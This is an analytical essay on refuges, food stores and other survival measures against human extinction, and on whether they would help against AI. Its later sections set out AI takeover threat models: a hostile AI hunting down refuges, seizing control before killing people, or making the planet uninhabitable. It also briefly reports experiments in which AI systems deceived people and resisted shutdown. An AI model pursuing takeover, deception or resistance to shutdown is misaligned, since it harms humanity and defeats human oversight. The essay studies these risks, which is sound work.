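# Survival Measures Against Human Extinction, and Whether They Could Matter for AI Risk

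## Survival measures and the extinction tail

Human extinction would mean the death of every person, or of so many that the rest could not feed themselves or reproduce. For several decades, researchers have studied its possible causes, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Most work against these dangers is meant to prevent a disaster or contain it early. A smaller body of work is about what people could prepare in advance so that, if those efforts fail, some of them survive and can rebuild.

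Survival measures are preparations meant mainly to help humanity survive and recover from extreme disasters. They include shelters, foods that do not depend on normal harvests, protective equipment for the people who run power and water systems, plans to keep a government working, and stores of seeds and knowledge. They are aimed at the extinction tail, the least likely and most severe disasters, in which nobody survives or the survivors cannot recover.

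### Catastrophe, extinction and failure to recover

A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide but need not end the species, and writers differ widely on how much damage qualifies. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10 percent of the world's population. *Climate Endgame*, a paper on extreme warming, sets the threshold at 25 percent of the population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of humanity, which exceeds the 10-million threshold but not the two percentage thresholds. The US Congress gave no numbers when it ordered a federal assessment of such dangers in December 2022. Its definition of global catastrophic risk, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*,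 covers events serious enough to harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. Congress reserved the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would result in human extinction. Philosophers often use that term more broadly, for anything that permanently wrecks humanity's prospects, whether or not people survive.

A nuclear war could be a global catastrophe and still fall far short of extinction. One group of climate modellers, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, estimates that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, most of them from hunger as smoke blocks the sun. A rival group expects less smoke and a milder outcome. Even on the worse estimate, some three billion people would still be alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

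A catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone could still cause extinction indirectly, if the survivors never recovered. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the example of a conventional war that turns nuclear and destroys so much that civilisation does not come back. People live on, perhaps for thousands of years, until they die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. The paper leaves open how likely this is.

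There are some reasons to expect recovery. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, an essay on an online forum, rates extinction as fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people and left 800,000. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) considers a much smaller group. Groups of about seventy people seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas, so Hanson assumes, for the sake of analysis, that a hundred survivors living close together would be enough, and that their descendants could return to today's numbers and productivity within twenty thousand years. But the founders of Polynesia already knew how to live off the sea and the land, which most people alive today do not.

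### Lives saved, and the chance that anyone lives

Ordinary disaster planning tries to lower expected deaths, the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by its probability. This works well for floods and ordinary epidemics but badly for disasters near extinction. As Hanson points out, someone who cared only about expected deaths would hardly mind whether a disaster killed 99 percent of people or 99.9 percent. In a world of eight billion, those death tolls differ by less than one percent, but the first leaves 80 million survivors and the second 8 million. Losing the last 800,000 people would cause extinction while adding only a hundredth of one percent to the death toll.

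Two hypothetical programmes show how far the goals can differ. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance in the coming century of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, and a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Each programme costs $10 billion. The first pays for vaccine factories and hospital capacity, which would halve the pandemic's death toll but do nothing in the worse disaster. The second builds and staffs a sealed refuge for 1,000 people, which would not help in the pandemic but would have a one-in-five chance of bringing its occupants through the worse disaster able to rebuild.

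| | Vaccine programme | Refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 20% × 50 million = 10 million | 1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1,000 = 0.2 |
| Cost per life saved | $1,000 | $50 billion |
| Chance of extinction afterwards | 1 in 1,000 (unchanged) | 1 in 1,250 |

By the usual measure of cost per life saved, the refuge is absurd, since it spends ten billion dollars to save an expected fifth of a life. But of the two programmes, only the refuge makes extinction less likely. Few real programmes have only one of these benefits. A store of good masks, for example, would save lives in a moderate pandemic as well as in an extreme one, and some of the argument over survival measures is about how large that everyday benefit is.

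Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, draws the same contrast between an unimpressive cost per life saved and a possibly impressive cost "per future generation allowed to exist". How much the second figure should count is a moral question. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone now living. On that view, a disaster that kills nearly everyone is almost as bad, so the money should go to the vaccines. The philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) takes the opposite view in *Existential Risks*, arguing that extinction now could prevent trillions of lives because a successful mammal species lasts about ten million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that critics object to focusing on hypothetical future people because it draws attention away from catastrophes that living people already suffer.

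Hanson's paper uses a power law to model the severity of disasters. For wars, earthquakes and some other disasters, the chance that severity S exceeds a level s is roughly P(S > s) = ks^−α, where k is a constant and a higher α means that the chance falls faster as s increases. For war deaths, α is about 0.41. Any value below 1 means that the few largest events account for most of the expected deaths. But nobody has data on events that killed most of humanity, so the shape of the curve at that extreme is a guess.

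Hanson tries two versions of how a disaster's severity determines its death toll. In the hard version, a disaster of severity S kills S people, or everyone if S exceeds the population. People differ little in their ability to resist, hardly any disaster stops just short of extinction, and one that kills everybody has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 each year. Refuges would be pointless, and prevention would be the only hope. In the soft version, people differ a lot, by distance, wealth, health or luck, and deaths D in a population T follow the rule 1/D = 1/S + 1/T. A disaster with ten times the severity needed to kill everyone in the hard version leaves one person in eleven alive. The yearly chance of fewer than a hundred survivors drops to 1 in 500,000. Close calls become possible, so it helps to lower the number of survivors needed to restart the species. Lowering it from a hundred to fifty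 would be worth as much as preventing a quarter of these disasters.

Neither curve is very reliable as a forecast. Beckstead objects that earthquakes and hurricanes hit physical limits long before they threaten the world, so a power law fitted to small ones cannot be extrapolated to extinction. The comparison is still a problem for supporters of survival measures, because the assumption under which refuges help also makes extinction about five hundred times less likely even without refuges.

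### The main kinds of measure

A refuge is a place where a group can survive a global catastrophe and then help with recovery. Hanson imagines stocked rooms deep in a mine with some way to watch the surface. Jebari wants people living in the refuge at all times, since anyone who enters after an outbreak begins may bring in the infection. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green (2019) suggest islands, possibly with bunkers and a nuclear submarine.

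Resilient food is food that people can still produce at scale when normal farming fails, such as seaweed, cold-tolerant crops or protein from microbes. It would be useful mainly because a nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact could cause several years of dim sunlight and cold. Stockpiles are simpler, and Jebari thinks scattered ones would be fairly cheap and would help in many kinds of disaster.

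Worker protection means masks, suits and clean indoor air for the people who supply food, water and electricity during a pandemic. A disease could kill far more people by leaving power stations without staff than by infection. ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts a "wildfire" scenario of this kind, in which one or more diseases cause food, water, power and policing to collapse.

Continuity of government covers the plans, communications and bunkers that let a state's leaders keep operating after a devastating attack. The best-known sites, including Cheyenne Mountain and Raven Rock, are American. Secrecy makes it hard to judge what these sites could do now.

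Seed and knowledge vaults hold what survivors would need to start again. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway stores crop seeds, and a knowledge vault would store books and technical instructions. Hanson doubts the books would be much use, because a hundred people cannot run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. He thinks they would get more use from hunter-gatherer tools and from people who know how to use them.

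### From fallout shelters to extinction research

Most survival infrastructure dates from the Cold War or copies what was built then. Switzerland went furthest. Beckstead reports about 300,000 communal bunkers there, with room for the whole population of 7.6 million plus another million people, and food for four and a half months. The United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers for its leaders, including one for Congress under a resort hotel, which a journalist exposed in the early 1990s. As Jebari notes, the builders of these shelters wanted to save as many people as possible from blast and fallout, or to protect officials and key military staff. They were not trying to prevent extinction. Four and a half months of food suits their aims because it would outlast the worst of the fallout, but it would run out early in a famine that lasted years.

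A few academic papers developed the idea of building refuges specifically against extinction. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that even a small reduction in the probability of extinction could be worth a great deal, because all future lives depend on humanity's survival, and worked through the cost of preventing an asteroid impact as an example. Matheny also noted that no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge existed to protect humanity against a range of dangers. Hanson's paper came out the same year. The argument had reached a general audience by October 2008, when the blog post *Delaying The Inevitable* (The Dish, 2008) quoted an essay that said refuges on Earth would probably be cheaper than refuges in space. Jebari published a detailed proposal in 2014, and in 2015 the journal *Futures* printed Beckstead's sceptical assessment alongside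 a paper by Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra on isolated refuges.

In the 2020s some people tried to move from papers to projects. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money. The *Refuges* page on its online forum, EA Forum, lists a project for shelters against biological weapons that started in June 2022 and a weekend meeting on shelters that August. In December 2024 a contributor estimated that the materials for one kind of shelter might cost as little as $10,000 a person. That shelter was meant to protect against "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical synthetic organisms that immune systems might fail to stop because their molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all known life. These are announcements and estimates, and none describes a refuge that has kept anyone alive. Governments moved more slowly, though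 the research organisation RAND (2024) published the assessment that Congress had ordered.

### Where AI comes in

Congress asked for that assessment to cover six threats. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), these included the use and development of AI, along with asteroids, nuclear war and severe pandemics. Listing AI separately is a little misleading, because AI could also cause some of the other disasters, and four ways it could do so are relevant here.

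- **A hostile AI.** An AI system acts on its own to disable or kill people. In the example that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use, a system improves itself unexpectedly fast and then wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere with its goals.
- **An AI-assisted pathogen.** AI speeds up biology, and a person or group uses it to make a disease worse than any in nature, or lets one escape. Governments take this seriously, at least in words: in August 2026 a White House official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", while outside experts criticised the staff it had assigned to the work.
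- **A nuclear war that AI helps to start.** AI feeds a false alarm, or pushes a crisis along faster than leaders can think. The disaster itself is then the familiar one of blast, fallout and perhaps years without normal harvests.
- **AI-enabled loss of infrastructure.** Attackers use AI to shut down electricity, communications or transport over a wide area, or people hand control of them to an AI that fails. Hanson explains why this could be so destructive: modern production needs constant input from many specialised systems, and a long failure of any one can bring down the rest.

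ÓhÉigeartaigh's review covers the first three of these and calls loss of control the one most directly linked to extinction. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, includes large-scale cyberattacks among the hazards it considers. It finds that no place on Earth is resilient against every hazard, though Australia does well against the widest range.

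A hostile AI might search for people hiding in a mine, whereas a virus, a famine or a power cut would not. Much of the disagreement over what survival measures are worth stems from this difference, and it comes down to four positions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues hold that prevention and early response can both fail, so some of the money should go to a last layer of defence that keeps a catastrophe from killing everyone. Beckstead puts runaway AI among the "overkill" scenarios, in which the enemy would be powerful enough to destroy anyone left in a refuge with little trouble. A more hopeful view is that an attack is less likely to succeed if people can live and work through it, which gives an AI that weighs its chances less reason to try. Sceptics about cost accept that survival measures might help in some disasters but expect the same money to do more elsewhere, partly because, as Beckstead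 argues, submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing bunkers already provide some of the protection a refuge would.

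## The case for a last layer of defence

New kinds of disaster happen all the time, but almost none of them could end the species. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain that a harmful process normally meets three obstacles, which they call defence layers, and has to get past all of them to cause extinction.

The first layer is prevention. People tend to copy and expand activities that help them and avoid those that hurt them, so a process that harms large numbers of people must either need little human help or get around this tendency. The second is response. Once people see that something is doing great harm, they may work together to limit it, and the harm spreads globally only if it hampers their cooperation or has too much momentum to stop. The third is resilience. People live all over the planet. Some are out of contact with everyone else for months at a time, and some have several years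 of stored food. To cause extinction, a global catastrophe must kill everyone or leave survivors who never recover.

Survival measures belong mostly to resilience, though the boundaries are not sharp. A store of masks might slow an epidemic before it went global, which counts as response, and might later keep the survivors' water supply running, which counts as resilience. Resilience also has a narrower meaning here than usual. *No Place to Hide?* uses the word more broadly, for a society's capacity to maintain its critical functions and its people's welfare through severe disruption. A country whose power grid restarts in days could do well by that standard and still have nothing that would help a few thousand survivors start again.

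Nuclear engineers have layered their defences like this for decades. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reproduces a five-level scheme that an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1996. The first level is conservative design and good construction, and the fifth is emergency response outside the plant after a lot of radioactive material has escaped. Nobody builds a reactor expecting to need the fifth level. The argument for a last layer against extinction is similar, in that it prepares for the possibility that the earlier layers fail, even though they will probably hold.

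### How disasters start and spread

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give each danger three labels, one for each layer of defence it has to get past. The label for its origin depends on how many people it takes to set it off and what they know. Nobody sets off natural risks, such as asteroids. The other risks fall into six classes.

| | Nobody involved foresees the harm | They foresee it but don't intend it | They intend it |
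|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen | Accident | Malicious |
| **Many people** | Latent | Commons | Conflict |

"Few" can mean one person, a company or a military unit, and "many" can mean the population of a major power. Asbestos was a small-scale example of a latent risk, since builders used it widely before anyone knew that it caused disease. The classes are useful because they need different kinds of prevention. Fail-safe design helps against accidents but does little about a commons risk, where people know about the damage but continue because no one can get everybody to stop.

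A risk's scaling label depends on how its damage grows. A large risk, such as an asteroid strike, is global before anyone can react. A leverage risk grows in a few big steps, often through systems that concentrate power, such as a chain of command in which a handful of people can start a nuclear war. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many moderate steps, so there are more chances to intervene. Early action against a cascading risk is worth much more than late action, because an outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. The response also has to survive the disaster it is meant for, so the paper warns against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

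The third label describes how the catastrophe finishes off the survivors, a phase that the paper calls the endgame. It works through five examples.

| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm triggers a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
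| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans before they can interfere with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

"Accident" now fits the AI agent better than "unseen", because the 2020 scheme defines an accident as a danger that its creators foresee but don't intend. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose "unseen" because nobody in 2020 knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave as the agent does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown, and sets out plans for containing a system that has escaped control. Developers can test for a known danger, so the change affects prevention but not the endgame label.

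### How a catastrophe could reach everyone

The endgame matters most for survival measures because it determines which of them could help. The false alarm and the asteroid start in unrelated ways but both end in years without harvests, so the same food supplies would help in either. The two nuclear wars in the table both spread by leverage but end differently. Survivors of the first need food, while survivors of the second may have enough to eat but lack the knowledge, tools and institutions to rebuild.

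Three of the five endgame classes are direct, meaning that the catastrophe itself kills everyone. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. The paper's examples are a gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet and a deadly toxin that spreads through the atmosphere. Moving to a remote island wouldn't help, and the paper suggests settlements on other planets as an eventual defence. But whether a danger is ubiquitous depends partly on what people have built. An airborne toxin reaches everyone who breathes outside air, but it might not reach people in a sealed shelter with their own air supply.

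A vector risk reaches people through other people or the things they carry. The obvious example is a very deadly disease with an incubation period so long that it spreads everywhere before anyone falls ill. Other proposed examples are harmful ideas and technical devices that people take wherever they go. To cause extinction directly, a vector has to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. A pathogen doesn't adjust its spread to reach people who have cut themselves off, so isolation is a good defence if it begins before the vector arrives and the group can support itself.

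A danger that is neither everywhere nor carried by people could still kill everyone by chance, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set this aside as too unlikely. That leaves agency risk, in which someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. The actor could be a person, a machine or, in principle, an alien. The actor need not intend to kill. For example, a government that gave its whole population, and then the world's, a treatment with a delayed lethal effect would count. Agency risk differs from the other classes because the actor can anticipate survival plans and act against them.

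Even so, the paper suggests that resilience measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down might help against both vectors and agents, and gives Jebari's permanently occupied underground refuges as an example. It doesn't estimate how well they would work against an agent, and how well they would do against a very capable AI is a separate dispute.

The two remaining classes are indirect. A habitat risk damages the environment until it can't easily support people. Dust from an asteroid could stop crops from growing for years, or an environmental change could push births below the level that replaces the population. A capability risk removes something a society needs to survive in the long run. The main example is the loss of civilisation, and another is a shift to a social order that can't adapt to new circumstances. Extinction might follow hundreds or thousands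 of years later.

Capability is the vaguest class, and priorities depend heavily on how we assess it. If civilisations rarely recover from collapse, every catastrophe bad enough to cause one is also an extinction risk, and help with rebuilding becomes very valuable. If they nearly always recover, attention should go to the dangers that can kill everyone directly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also note that the line between direct and indirect risks is blurry. A disaster that killed 99.9999 percent of people today would leave about 8,000 alive, so it would technically be an indirect risk. But anything that deadly must have some way of reaching almost everybody, so preparing for it should involve the same questions as preparing for a direct risk.

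### The arithmetic of three layers

The model assigns a probability to each layer for any one danger over a set period, such as the years to 2100. Let c be the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe at all. Let g be the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened, and let e be the probability that it ends in extinction, given that it has become global. Extinction requires all three steps, so its probability p is

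p = c × g × e

The layers don't have to be independent for this to hold. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the ordinary multiplication rule applies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about a similar formula for catastrophes caused by AI.

Equal relative cuts to c, g or e therefore reduce p equally. Suppose c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05. Then p is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three lowers p to 1 in 2,000, even though that means a cut of 5 percentage points in c, 10 in g or 2.5 in e. Someone choosing between layers should compare how many times they could halve each probability with the resources they have.

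A danger that few people would survive once it had gone global might have c at 0.05, g at 0.5 and e at 0.9, which makes p 0.0225. A refuge programme that cut e to 0.8 would lower p to 0.02, a fall of only 11 percent. Cutting c from 0.05 to about 0.044 would have the same effect. Probabilities close to 1 are usually hard to halve, and the authors advise spending elsewhere in such cases. In their example, g is close to 1 because a large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food rather than to a response that can't work.

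The refuge programme cut the probability of extinction by 11 percent, or 0.0025, while halving e in the first example cut it by only 0.0005. If the two cost the same, the refuge programme is five times as valuable, because the danger it addresses is so much larger. The halving rule compares layers within one danger, so it doesn't show which danger to work on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address this. They suggest writing out the formula for many dangers at once and assuming how each probability responds to money, but they don't do so themselves.

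They also offer no estimates of e for any particular danger, and the literature provides little basis for them. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that it is unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. A small e leaves room for survival measures to halve it further, but it also means that the danger contributes little to p.

### Dividing a budget

The paper's main practical conclusion is that a large budget should usually include significant sums for each of prevention, response and resilience. This is because each layer has diminishing returns. The first money spent on it pays for the cheap and effective measures, and later money buys less. In a separate essay on setting priorities, Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many unrelated problems of very different difficulty, each doubling of resources tends to produce the same benefit, since the easier problems are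 solved with less money.

A made-up example shows how this leads to a portfolio. Suppose the world has already spent $8 billion on preventing some danger, $4 billion on response and $1 billion on resilience, and that doubling the total for any layer halves the chance of getting past it. Another $1 billion would halve p if it went to resilience, but would reduce p by only 20 percent if it went to response and 11 percent if it went to prevention. A donor with up to $3 billion should give it all to resilience. Once resilience also has $4 billion, further money should be split equally between resilience and response until each has $8 billion. Only a donor with more than $11 billion should fund all three layers. This is why the authors say that defence in depth tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot.

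Resilience came out ahead there because it started with the least money. With some other starting sums, prevention would have come out ahead. The result also changes if money isn't equally effective in each layer. If e is near 1 and each doubling of spending barely lowers it, resilience should get a small share or none. The portfolio argument alone therefore doesn't show that the world should spend more on survival measures. That conclusion also requires evidence that present spending is low and that more would reduce e, and the 2020 paper gives no figures for either.

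Returns don't always diminish. *Quantifying optimal resource allocation strategies for controlling epidemics* (2023) models the choice between preventing and treating a disease. In the model, a mixture is most likely to be best when both programmes have diminishing returns, but the whole budget should go to one of them when both have constant or increasing returns. Some survival measures probably have increasing returns at first. Half a sealed refuge protects nobody, whereas half a stock of masks protects about half as many people as the full stock. A funder who can't afford to finish the refuge should buy the masks or support another layer.

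All of this assumes that the goal is to reduce extinction risk. People who also care about other harms have more reason to favour the early layers. Grilo (2024), in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, would put more into prevention than response, and more into response than resilience.

### Dangers nobody foresaw

Anyone who uses the formula has to name a danger first, but Jebari makes a case for survival measures without naming one. It concerns "black swan" extinction events, which nobody has foreseen and whose probability nobody can estimate.

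Engineers face a milder version of the problem. Complex systems such as nuclear power stations tend to fail because of unexpected circumstances, gaps in theory, heavier loads than the designers planned for, or human error. Jebari thinks these could also cause extinction. For example, a nuclear war might have unpredicted effects if it coincided with unusual volcanic activity. Engineers can't list every such combination, so they give up some performance to protect against their own mistakes.

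One way to do this is to add a safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, the engineers might limit traffic to 50 tons, or even 10. They don't need to know what might weaken the bridge. Jebari sees humanity's large numbers and wide distribution as a similar safety factor. He suspects that human diversity is another, though no one can say in advance which kind of diversity will matter.

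The other method, which Jebari's refuges are based on, is a series of safety barriers. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls, soldiers with boiling oil, and sometimes a secret way out for the nobility. Each barrier should be enough to prevent the disaster on its own. The failure of one shouldn't cause the next to fail, and they should differ as much as possible, so that whatever defeats the first doesn't automatically defeat the rest. Lifeboats, a modern example, are useful whether the ship has hit a rock or caught fire, so the shipbuilder doesn't have to guess which will happen.

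This is a better argument for resilience in particular than the portfolio argument. People usually need some idea of a disaster's cause to prevent it, but they can prepare to survive it if they know how it would reach them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' endgame classes suggest that there are only a few ways it could. Years of food would help against any loss of harvests, including one with a cause that nobody has thought of. The argument is weakest for agency risks, since survival measures are much less useful if someone is attacking them. It also gives no basis for deciding how much to spend, because its premise is that the probabilities are unknown.

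### Layers that fail together

Jebari's condition that barriers be independent is hard to meet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if they always failed under the same conditions, in which case nine of them would add nothing. The paper also compares seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively finds that many of them share weaknesses.

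The formula p = c × g × e holds despite this problem, but the estimates people put into it may be wrong. e should be the chance of extinction in a world where prevention and response have already failed, perhaps because governments were at war or had stopped functioning. A refuge that relies on those governments for fuel or replacement staff will do worse in that world than it did in a peacetime exercise.

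Halving c halves p only if g and e stay the same, and changing one layer can also change the others. In the first example, c was 0.1 and g × e was 0.01. Suppose half of those catastrophes would come from clumsy attackers and have a 0.1 percent chance of leading to extinction, while the other half would come from skilled attackers and have a 1.9 percent chance. A programme that stopped all the clumsy attackers would halve c, but p would fall by only 5 percent, from 0.001 to 0.00095, because nearly all the danger came from the skilled attackers.

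Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such interactions. In their example, travel restrictions slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable. The same restrictions might also hinder terrorists. Gruetzemacher describes a more hopeful interaction. Stopping an AI that had escaped control might require shutting down networks or even electricity, and leaders would be more willing to order this if they knew people would still have food and medicine. In that case, spending on resilience would also improve the response, and the formula would understate its value if it counted only the change in e.

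Compound disasters are a further gap. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two aircraft on a runway at Tenerife. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and the diverted planes crowded Tenerife so badly that aircraft had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Two global catastrophes in quick succession could likewise cause extinction when humanity would have survived either alone. An analyst who calculates p for each danger separately and adds up the results will miss this. Slower changes can also weaken the layers. For instance, as economies become more specialised and interdependent, survivors may find it harder to manage without the rest of the world.

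Later work pays more attention to these interactions. *Climate Endgame* uses "societal fragility" to mean the potential for smaller damage to spiral into a global catastrophe through a society's weaknesses and bad responses. *No Place to Hide?* treats risk as a combination of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and, in some versions, the response, which can make matters worse. *Democratising Risk* criticises much existential risk research for relying on simplistic models built around separate threats, and says that researchers on ordinary disasters have better methods. This criticism applies only partly to the 2020 paper, which has a section on conditions that weaken all the layers but leaves them out of its formula.

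Sienicki and Sienicki extend the arithmetic beyond extinction. They also count the permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future and any means of getting it back. If P(C) is the probability of a global catastrophe that AI brings about, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after it, the total risk is

P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(a permanent loss without any such catastrophe)

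Food stores and refuges could raise Q, but they would not affect the second term, which includes futures where people gradually hand over control to AI systems and remain alive and well fed.

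## The case that survival measures fail against a hostile AI

People who expect survival measures to fail against a hostile AI have in mind a system that is better than humans at planning, science and engineering, tries to kill everyone, and keeps trying after its first attempt.

A hostile AI could plan around any refuge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the same warning about agency risks in general. Beckstead argues that a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way other survivors couldn't. Beckstead puts runaway AI in an "overkill" class of disasters because the people inside wouldn't survive. Some other disasters in that class, such as self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere, would destroy refuges along with everything else, while an AI, like an alien invader, could go after whoever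 was left.

Beckstead spends only two sentences on this and doesn't explain how the AI would find anybody. The missing steps are fairly easy to supply.

### Finding the refuges

A refuge for a hundred people needs land, excavation, staff, and deliveries of food and fuel, and most of these leave records that an AI could read before it attacked. Secrecy would help, but it's hard to maintain while raising money and recruiting. One working group that wanted to build refuges promoted them as a defence against a wide range of "non-agentic" dangers, a category that excludes hostile AI. In a discussion of the group's plans, one contributor wanted some refuges to be very secret but firmly opposed trying this with the first.

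An AI that missed a refuge at first could keep looking. If it had, to make up a number, a 5 percent chance each year of finding any given refuge, the chance of that refuge staying hidden for n years would be 0.95^n, or 36 percent after twenty years and 0.6 percent after a hundred. Of a thousand such refuges, about six would remain after a century and almost certainly none after two centuries. Building ten thousand instead would add roughly 45 years. In a pandemic, a refuge only has to last through the worst of it, because the danger falls as the disease runs out of hosts. But if an AI never stops searching, building more refuges only delays extinction.

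A hostile AI would also have time to kill everyone. Campaigners who criticised a RAND study of extinction scenarios objected that it had concentrated on how hard it is to kill everyone, when an AI would only have to take control first. They argued that this might require few deaths, as in the Netherlands in 1940, where nine million people surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. Once people had permanently lost control, the AI could kill them by any method and would have billions of years to do it.

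The Dutch example supports only part of this argument. It shows how easily a country can fall, but the Netherlands was free again five years later because other countries had kept fighting. The "no hurry" argument works only if the AI's victory is worldwide and permanent. In that case, a five-year or even fifty-year supply of food would not change the outcome.

### Death without a search

The best-known advocates of the view that AI would kill everyone don't think it would need to hunt people down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. One of its online supplements, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, describes an AI that boils the oceans to cool its computers, turns the Earth's matter into space probes, and surrounds the sun with collectors that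 leave too little light for plants. Even a perfectly hidden refuge would fail along with the rest of the planet, whether or not the AI knew it was there.

An AI that hunts people is an agency risk, while one that ruins the planet as a by-product of its own projects is more like a habitat risk, or a ubiquity risk if it leaves nowhere to live. Food stores normally help against habitat risks because harvests eventually return, but in this case the harvests wouldn't return.

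Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident, though not certain. In another supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write, "It's overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone." They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably save the friend, but that chance is no reason to drink the poison.

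David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. In an essay for Elon University's collection *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Krueger writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and mainly calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Krueger thinks other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

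Krueger was answering the editors' question about emotional, social and ethical capacities, not writing about bunkers. Learning to cope with a changing job market is pointless if everyone dies. But survival measures are meant to prevent that, so the remark counts against them only if the overkill argument is right.

### Survival without control

Even a refuge that kept its occupants alive might not save what people care about. The occupants could survive but be permanently disempowered, and this could happen without an attack.

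*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power through ordinary competition, as machines become better or cheaper than they are at work, decision-making, art and even companionship. Institutions that once needed human participation could then grow without it, and so would have less reason to serve human interests. The paper contends that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to stop this. It also suggests that the process could end in extinction, because keeping people well takes a lot of resources, which they would no longer have the power to claim.

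Humanity could gradually lose control to AI through many small, often rational decisions to delegate, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The paper defines humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Delegating doesn't by itself mean losing control, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace a system.

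It's hard to see how a refuge could help with this. There is no distinct event to wait out, and nobody would know when to close the doors. Beckstead similarly left totalitarian regimes and slow cultural decline out of the 2015 assessment because they aren't naturally described as catastrophes and refuges would do little about them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption and that people never challenge the systems taking over. This criticism seems fair, since people have often fought changes that took away their work or power. But they would resist through laws, strikes and elections, so survival measures such as seed vaults would still not help.

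### Would the AI want everyone dead?

The overkill argument assumes that the AI either aims to kill everyone or doesn't care whether its projects do. Soares defends the second possibility in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that an AI completely indifferent to people would use the energy in the biosphere and the sun because it could do more with that energy than without it.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that this ignores how little the AI would gain. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, and Christiano estimates that the extra resources from killing everyone would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. Even a faint preference for human survival would then be enough for the AI to spare people. People spend larger shares of their income on preserving wilderness, or on honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano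 still thought an AI takeover had something like a 50 percent chance of killing billions, but mostly for other reasons, such as a war between rival AI systems in which a few days' advantage mattered.

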